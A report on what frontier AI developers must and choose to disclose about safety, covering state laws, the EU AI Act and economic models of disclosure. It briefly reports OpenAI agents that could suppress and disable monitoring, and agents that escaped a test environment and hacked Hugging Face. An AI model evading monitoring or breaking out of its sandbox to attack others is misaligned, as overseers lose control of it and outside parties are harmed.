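# Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosure of Safety Information by Frontier AI Developers

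## What frontier AI developers must report today and what they choose to report

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They learn a great deal about a model's dangers before anyone else can, because their staff test it, read its logs and often use it within the company before customers get access. Safety disclosure means sharing that knowledge with people outside the company. It is mandatory when a law requires the developer to inform the public, a regulator or an auditor, and voluntary otherwise. Some mandatory disclosures are confidential filings, which the authority that receives them does not publish.

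Publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports became customary among frontier AI developers before any American statute required it. A safety framework describes how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do at given danger levels. A transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card, is released with a model and describes its uses, tests and risks. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice. It also found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory.

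California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed a first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats all three laws as versions of one regulatory template. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 came earlier and takes a different approach.

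### The kinds of safety information

Safety information about frontier models falls into seven kinds: safety frameworks, test methods and results, safeguards, security, internal deployment, incidents, and risk forecasts.

A developer's leadership and policy staff write its safety framework. Regulators want the framework so they can judge the company's later conduct against it, and researchers want it so they can compare companies. Test methods and results come from evaluation teams, sometimes with help from outside evaluators the developer has given access to the model. Governments want this information to help judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and business customers want it before they build on the model. Methods and results should be reported together because readers can't tell from a score alone whether a model failed a test because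 it lacks the capability or because the testers might have given it too little time or poor tools.

Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and refusals that a developer uses to try to prevent misuse of a model's dangerous capabilities. Security mainly means protecting the model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Engineers inside the company know the details of both, while regulators and customers want to know whether the protections work. Attackers want to know this too, which is one reason full publication is not always best.

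Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Outsiders can hardly observe it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that in October 2026 OpenAI reported finding that agents it was running internally (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Regulators have an interest in such a finding, but they would have had little chance of discovering it without a report from the company or an employee.

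Outsiders often see part of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face could study the intrusion into its own systems, but OpenAI held the record of what the agents had done before they escaped. Emergency agencies, victims and rival developers could all use that record. Finally, risk forecasts are a developer's expectations of what its future models will be able to do and what dangers will follow. Research leaders hold these forecasts, and legislators could use them more than anyone, because writing a statute takes longer than training a new model. California law requires a developer's framework to address ten topics, but none of them is a forecast of this sort.

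Relevance is how much a piece of information, if true, would help its reader judge the risk or make a decision. Reliability is how far a reader can trust a report to be accurate, unbiased and verifiable.

### Four positions between free choice and compulsion

The terms "mandatory" and "voluntary" are too coarse to describe what the statutes do. Disclosure falls into four categories, ranging from free choice to compulsion: purely voluntary disclosure, voluntary disclosure that is punishable if false, disclosure whose content the developer chooses but is bound by once published, and disclosure whose content the law fixes.

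Developers face no legal consequence for making or withholding purely voluntary disclosures. The California Legislature deliberately left some disclosures voluntary. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to go beyond the statutory minimum in their transparency reports and to report serious incidents with models below the statutory size. SB 53 also did not compel the disclosure of much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack. The statute did not cover the attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, because its definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe. OpenAI still announced the attack, and its spokesman later told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on it.

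President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable; Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor could produce a good deal of information about a developer, but no court can make a signatory hire one under the accord.

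Most public statements by an AI developer carry some legal risk, because general law on deceptive business practices applies to them. SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company can therefore incur a penalty under this rule for a safety claim it volunteered but not for staying silent, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to recommend saying less.

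On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case that tests how far liability for safety promises extends. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claims include public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive, and he wants the court to order changes in its conduct and take away any profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The court has not ruled. If Bonta wins on deception, OpenAI will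 be liable for assurances that no disclosure statute required, and the remedy could go well beyond the fines in SB 53.

The safety framework is the main example of content that the developer chooses but must follow once published. A large developer in California must publish one, and the statute lists the topics it must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The developer decides what the thresholds are and which safeguards apply at each, but it violates the statute if it then fails to comply with its own framework. National Law Review notes that Illinois likewise exposes a company to penalties as soon as its practice departs from its published commitments. Developers can loosen these constraints by writing vague commitments that are hard to break, or by changing their commitments, provided that they publish a materially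 modified framework within 30 days and justify the change. New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's, since it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of how they approach it.

The state statutes dictate less of what developers disclose than their length suggests. Every frontier developer that releases a new model must publish seven items: its website, a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A reader can check most of these in minutes, but they reveal almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. The law only partly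 determines what these summaries contain, because it sets the topics but leaves developers to design the tests.

### "Trust but verify"

California arrived at this mixture after a broader bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, and convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 along the report's lines. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, presents the new version as building on the report's "trust, but verify" approach. Ziosi (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. AI changes so quickly that regulating early may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease that dilemma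 by producing evidence. The companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and later legislation can draw on what they find.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The state receives incident reports and periodic summaries of the risks of internal use, it can sue over false statements, and the law protects employees who report dangers. But SB 53 does not give any office the power to repeat a developer's tests, and it does not require an outside audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess their models, but they do not have to use them. A committee of the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" before it passed. Ziosi and her co-authors, who favour the approach, accept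 that California still has to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Since the work, one of them has moved to Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53 filings, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

### The law in December 2026

All three state statutes use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the preceding year. The statutes also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident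 must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The required risk assessments do not cover harms below that scale, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

The EU's AI Act applies more widely. Article 53 covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, with lighter duties for some open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes how providers can meet these duties. Providers may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did that summer, but the duties still apply to them,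 and they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What the developer owes | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Framework; transparency report; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Public for the framework and transparency report; Office of Emergency Services, in confidence, for the rest | In force since January 1, 2026; transparency report at release; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
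| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | Same thresholds, for models that developers build, deploy or operate in New York | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts and a share of the regulator's costs | Public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2027; new ownership statement every two years; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement |
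| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and machine-readable risk summaries | Public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028; new ownership statement every year; incidents within 72 hours | As in New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; summary of training content | EU AI Office on request; those firms; public for the training summary | Since August 2, 2025; models already on the market by August 2, 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
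| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; security; reports of serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same dates; incidents without undue delay | Same |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Safety framework; a report on each model | EU AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Model report by the time of release | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
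| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls; external auditor; board committee | No enforceable duty to anyone | Signed September 29, 2026 | None |

The state statutes require developers to publish certain documents but let them redact parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This preserves a record for investigators, but readers of the published version cannot tell whether the redactions were justified.

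All frontier developers in the three states must provide the short transparency report and the incident reports, and none may make false statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a company that trains a model above the computing threshold and has less than $500 million in revenue faces no fine under these statutes for violating them. The legislators wanted to spare smaller firms, though California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that such firms may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

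The state fines are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies, and far less for the industry's leaders, though several violations would add up. Under the European formula, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission gained the power to impose such fines on model providers only on August 2, 2026, so the higher European ceiling has had little time to influence them. In all three states, the larger fines, of up to $1 million or $3 million, require a lawsuit by the attorney general. Members of the public cannot bring one, although California employees can sue over retaliation. In New York and Illinois, the agency that receives the ownership statements can itself impose a smaller penalty of $1,000 a day if a statement is missing or false.

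No federal statute displaces these state requirements. Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation as of December 2, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the administration's attempts to limit state AI laws by other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and cut off states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the Commission's statement is still a proposal.

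The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, comes closest to a replacement. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on them in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state statutes regulate. On November 19 one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. Her version would also require disclosure and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, in which AI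 systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. That would bring federal law closer to covering risk forecasts, which the states have not regulated. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which improves the outline's chances, but Trahan has not released the full text, and somebody would still have to decide when a state law counts as more protective.

Some states are moving ahead with their own rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that California published recommendations for further legislation on November 18, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He opposes a three-year limit on state action in the federal proposal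 because "three years is a lifetime in AI", he told the panel that Keith covered.

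## Why companies disclose without being forced, and when they stay silent

How much these laws add depends on what developers would publish without them. Economists have long studied the same problem for sellers of ordinary goods and companies that report to investors, and their benchmark result favours voluntary disclosure. Under certain conditions, almost every company will reveal what it knows, including mediocre results, because outsiders assume the worst about companies that stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Most of the conditions fail at least partly for frontier AI, and developers publish much less than the benchmark predicts.

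### How silence unravels

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces the argument to work by Viscusi in 1978 and to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose, for example, that a developer's safety quality is a number from 0 to 100, that every number is equally likely, and that each developer knows its own. Outsiders see the number only if the developer publishes it, and they value a silent developer at the average of all the silent ones.

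If nobody published, outsiders would value every developer at 50. A developer at 80 would lose 30 points by staying silent, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 50. The developers still silent are between 0 and 50, so outsiders now value them at 25. Those above 25 then publish too, which lowers the average to 12.5, and so on. To find where the process stops, let t be the quality below which developers stay silent. The average silent developer then has quality t/2. A developer at t must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so t = t/2. This is true only when t = 0, so every developer above 0 publishes.

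The argument depends on four conditions. Outsiders must be able to check the claims, or a developer at 10 could claim to be at 90. Publishing must be free for the developer. Outsiders must know that the developer has the information, and they must treat its silence with suspicion. The argument also assumes that a company gains when outsiders think its product is safer.

Verrecchia dropped the assumption of free disclosure in 1983, a year after Jovanovic had done the same. Suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 15 points, perhaps because rivals learn something from it. A developer at t now gets t − 15 if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't:

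t − 15 = t/2, so t = 30.

Developers below 30 stay silent, and outsiders value them all at 15. A developer at 29 would keep only 14 points after the disclosure cost, so it prefers to be valued the same as the worst developers. The outsiders' valuation is right on average, but they can't tell a developer at 29 from one at 1.

Dye (1985) kept disclosure free and relaxed a different condition. In his model a company may have no information, and it can't prove that it has none. Take 200 developers, of which 100 have no test result and 100 have results spread evenly from 0 to 100. The untested developers have an average quality of 50. If the tested developers below t stay silent, there are t of them, with an average quality of t/2. Outsiders therefore value silence at

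(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t).

Setting this equal to t gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41.4. About 41 developers with poor results therefore stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from the 100 that have no results. Outsiders value every silent developer at about 41, which benefits a developer with a result of 5 but hurts the untested developers, whose average is 50.

Tested developers can stay silent and be taken for developers with no result, even when few developers lack one. If only one developer in ten lacks a result, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 24. The disclosure cost and the chance of having no result also reinforce each other. With a cost of 15 and an even chance of having no result, the threshold rises to about 57, so a tested developer of above-average quality can prefer silence, and only about a fifth of all developers publish anything.

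Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two obstacles by treating each company's disclosure cost as random and hidden from outsiders. A company with no information is then one with an infinite cost. They also show that a disclosure cost doesn't have to produce silence, contrary to a common misreading of the theory. If a few silent companies might be extremely bad, they lower the average for silent companies so much that all the others disclose despite the cost. When they fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that managers often volunteered bad news. Costs that differ between companies can explain this, whereas a single fixed cost would rule it out.

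### What AI companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers in the United States have run since 2023, is the broadest measure of what AI companies disclose. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that introduced the project, described the project's aim as encouraging developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models.

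*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies reported on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public sources with some help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

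IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the project's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. The best-known frontier developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and xAI at 14.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
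| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Company reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; public sources for six |

Scores fell by 17 points between the last two editions, but the two are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. For example, companies had previously earned a point for describing a model's capabilities in very general terms, but now had to list the capabilities they had specifically trained for. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an October news report that still treats the third edition as the latest, also advises caution about the drop.

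Participation is better evidence of a decline in transparency than raw scores are. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, reports that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that dropped out. Rankings are also less affected than raw scores by changes to the indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

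Most of the indicators have little to do with severe risks, so a company's total is a limited measure of its safety disclosure. On the indicators that do concern safety, 12 of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Eight listed the safeguards they had added in the later stages of training, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives, because good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could increase a company's liability.

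The companies chose the models for scoring in May 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect and before California passed SB 53. The scores therefore cover a period when nearly all of this disclosure was voluntary. If the benchmark held, only the companies with the worst results would have stayed silent about risk.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on incentives common to the industry. The range of scores in the Index supports this up to a point. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM's score is weak evidence of how much a frontier developer would lose by being equally open. IBM put the total cost of the scored model at about $10 million, and the details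 of such a model are probably worth far less to a competitor than those of a leading system. Wan and colleagues also report that the developers whose models seem to use the most computing power disclose the least about it. If disclosure is more damaging commercially for developers closer to the frontier, that would produce much the same spread of scores as differences in corporate priorities.

### Where the conditions fail

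Outsiders can check few of the safety claims that developers make. In the 2025 Index, only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluations, and no company did so for its safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high capability score reflects ability or memorized answers. SB 53 makes lying about catastrophic risk riskier for developers, but it doesn't give readers a way to tell a rigorous test from a feeble one. If a weak developer can publish much the same assurances as a strong one, the strong one gains little by disclosing, and unravelling may never start.

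Disclosure can also harm a company. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage, and about training data because of copyright lawsuits. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. These risks apply mostly to information about how developers build models, and much safety information gives away less. Eight companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, which Wan and colleagues think companies can do with little or no loss of security. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A developer's claim that secrecy is necessary should therefore be judged separately for each piece of information.

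Customers are the main audience that could punish silence, but they bear little of the catastrophic risk. If a model helps someone attack a city's water supply, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. In the earlier example, suppose each point of safety quality is worth only w points to the developer, because customers care about just part of the harm. Publishing is then worthwhile only if w × t/2 is at least 15, which makes the threshold 30/w. When w is 0.5, developers below 60 stay silent, and when w is 0.3 or less, nobody publishes.

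This also weakens the argument that fear of a few terrible developers will push all the others to disclose. The worst developer could cause a catastrophe, but the argument works only if the people who judge the company would suffer from the disaster or care enough to act on the possibility. The Index gives some indirect support for this explanation. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, and so asks for more information. But even these customers have more reason to ask about errors and legal exposure than about harm to strangers.

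Safety disclosures can benefit rivals that contribute nothing. A developer that explains how one of its safeguards failed has to fund the investigation and accept the embarrassment, and its competitors can then fix the same fault. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reciprocal system in which only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. Commercially sensitive details about how companies build and deploy their models would go only to governments. Reciprocity would reward developers for sharing, but partly by withholding the lessons from companies that don't take part, including any that need them most.

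Outsiders often don't know what a developer has tested, the situation Dye described. If a company releases a model without any result on biological weapons, it may have run no test, run one that was inconclusive, or found something alarming. Companies can usually offer an innocent explanation for saying nothing. Among those that declined to take part in the 2025 Index, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to enterprises, and another that its team was too busy. Some or all of these explanations may be true, which makes silence hard to interpret. The state laws limit such excuses by requiring large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, although this duty can also change which tests a company runs.

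### How people respond to missing information

Even if outsiders know a company has information, they may not be suspicious enough when it stays silent. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that unravelling is often incomplete in other markets. For example, makers of healthy food tend to volunteer nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. The paper also reports an experiment on how people choose between AI systems of unknown quality.

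The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether a skin image showed signs of cancer. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. The label was truthful but incomplete, because every good system had a high-accuracy label and so did a third of the lemons. Seven of the eight systems with that label were therefore good when the pool had three lemons, but only one of the four was good when it had nine.

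The label did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them avoid lemons. Participants could earn up to 300 coins in each block of ten decisions. Those who saw the label earned about 36 more coins per block than those who saw nothing when there were three lemons, and 24 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins and not statistically significant. Thirty people received full information about a pool with nine lemons, and they earned about 91 coins more than participants who saw nothing. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time.

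These results support disclosure that is incomplete but easy to use, at least in markets where most products are decent. They can't show whether sellers would volunteer the information, because the researchers decided what to reveal. Participants who saw no labels overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when they were common, and their estimates did not improve significantly with experience. If real buyers make the same mistake, they won't be sceptical enough of silent companies in markets where most products are bad. The participants also lost money when they picked a lemon, which gave them a stronger reason to be careful than most customers have when the danger is to someone else.

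Erlei and colleagues also show why disclosing one measure may not lead to disclosure of the rest. The developer of a lemon with a high accuracy score has a strong incentive to advertise the score and say nothing about the poor data behind it. The worked example above reduces safety to a single number, but a frontier developer can choose among dozens of measures, and outsiders would have to notice which ones it left out.

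Repeated silence may be harder to sustain than a single omission. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) models a company whose managers receive private news at random times between mandatory reports. The longer they say nothing, the less investors think the company is worth, because bad news is more likely to have arrived. Managers may then switch from announcing only good news to announcing everything. Dye (2017) found that higher damages for withholding information could reduce disclosure, since investors who expect compensation worry less about silence. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski find that higher damages can instead increase disclosure over time, if the damages and the legal test of what counts as important information are well matched. Their model depends on a market that constantly revalues the company. No such market price responds to a developer's silence about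 safety, so the pressure on its managers is likely to be weaker and slower.

### What developers have published unprompted

Developers have still published much that no law required, including OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic released findings from one million consumer conversations with its Claude models and an analysis of the economic tasks people use them for. IBM named the sources of its licensed training data, and both IBM and Writer disclosed what their models had cost to build. OpenAI also published information on how its models affect users' mental health after release. The Index awards no points for this information, and it falls outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators can only require the kinds of information they have thought of, and a company that studies its own users may find a problem years before a law covers it.

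Companies disclose voluntarily for several reasons. Business customers ask for information before they buy. Publishing terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, and a public list of changes makes a model easier to build on. Wan and colleagues think that some companies may also publish more than the EU requires to stay on good terms with its regulator. Reputation also matters, though perhaps not much. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all finished in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues attribute this to large companies wanting to avoid a very low rank but seeing little benefit in a high one.

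Public pressure can get companies to disclose a lot without legislation. When the Index team first asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies it scored published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. By the time Kolt and colleagues published their paper that year, leading developers had promised the American government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and some had promised the British government early access to models for safety research. Kolt and colleagues noted that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini were already reporting some of the information the paper called for.

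Companies can easily neglect such promises once attention moves elsewhere. Under the Biden administration, 16 companies committed to certain security practices for their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about those practices, according to a count that Wan and colleagues cite. Disclosure improved in 2025, partly because the Index team asked for it. Companies can also stop publishing what they once shared. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but none of the three in 2025, when it still ranked third in the Index.

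## How a duty to disclose changes what companies test and do

A company that is legally required to publish what it knows can protect itself by knowing less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe a paradox in which a seller who can test its own product will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Their model leaves out the cost of testing, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, so that cost can't explain why a seller wouldn't test.

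### When ignorance pays

Suppose that an AI model is worth 100 to customers if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, and that the two are equally likely. The developer doesn't know which it is, but can find out with a test that costs 10. Customers pay what they expect the model to be worth. They can check a published result, but they can't see whether a developer that publishes nothing ran the test.

If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests will publish a good result and hide a bad one. Customers who expect every developer to test will take silence as a sign of failure and pay nothing. Testing then earns the developer ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 10 = 40 on average, and not testing earns it 0, so it tests. It would also test if customers expected no developer to. Customers would then pay 50 if a developer published no result, so a developer that tested could sell for 100 after a good result and 50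 after a bad one, an average of 65 after the cost of the test.

Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose any result they have, and they obey. A developer that discloses nothing must then have no result, so customers pay 50 for its untested model. Testing still earns 40, so nobody tests. If the law requires the test as well as the disclosure, a developer that skips the test earns 50 minus the expected penalty, so it will test if that penalty is above 10. A regulator that catches one offender in four would need a fine of more than 40.

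| Rule | Payoff from testing | Payoff from not testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure, testing unseen | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 10 = 40 | 0 | Tests, and publishes only good results |
| Duty to disclose any result | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 10 = 40 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 | Doesn't test |
| Duty to test and disclose | 40 | 50 − expected penalty | Tests if the expected penalty is above 10 |

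This argument against mandates is weaker than it seems. Customers in the example pay a fair price on average whether or not anyone tests, so the test costs 10 and makes nobody safer. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that only provides foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. He found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. On his account, some of the testing that a mandate discourages wastes money.

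A safety test does more than reveal a danger early if somebody acts on the result. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an unsafe one would do 60 of damage to strangers if released. If the developer would hold back a model it knew to be unsafe, a test that costs 10 prevents 30 of damage on average. But because the strangers aren't customers, the developer doesn't count that benefit. Under a duty to disclose results, it still compares 40 if it tests with 50 if it doesn't, so it doesn't test.

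### Who pays for the harm

A developer weighs testing and disclosure differently if it has to pay for the damage its product causes. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say that earlier work left liability out. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* compares the two disclosure rules under no liability, negligence and strict liability. In the paper's model, each firm makes a different product and has its own cost of testing. Customers know the average risk across products, but they can't see a particular product's risk or tell whether the firm knows it. A firm that knows its product's risk can prove what it is, for instance by having a reputable outsider attest to its results.

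Their result without liability is milder than the paradox. Write h for the harm a product will cause on average, π(h) for the firm's profit when customers know h, and E for an average over all possible products. Under a mandate, learning h is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm. This is its average profit when customers know the true harm, minus its profit when they assume average harm. The difference is positive, because a firm that knows how risky its product is can set a better price. Firms with cheap tests therefore still test under a mandate, although fewer do so than under voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure makes testing more attractive in two ways: a firm can hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test suffers from customers' suspicion of silence.

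Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate reveals bad results and spares untested firms from undeserved suspicion, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so customers learn of more good results. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. They show that when the demand curve is a straight line, testing under a mandate is worth half as much to a firm as it is to society, so firms would test too little under a mandate alone.

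Negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, changes nothing in the model. Firms take the required care, so courts never find them liable, and customers bear the harm as before. Strict liability, under which a firm pays however careful it was, removes the conflict. Customers know they will receive compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. The firm still wants to know the risk because it will pay for any harm.

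In this economic model the victims are customers, but the worst harm from a frontier AI model would fall largely on strangers. Strict liability can still encourage testing if the developer is able to pay for the damage. In the example, a developer that must pay the full 60 of damage earns 50 − 30 = 20 by releasing an untested model and 40 by testing, because it holds back a model that fails. If its assets cover only 20 of the damage, releasing the untested model earns 50 − 10 = 40, the same as testing, so the incentive to test disappears. A catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer owns, so liability is least dependable for the harms that the state disclosure laws address.

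### Developers that already suspect a problem

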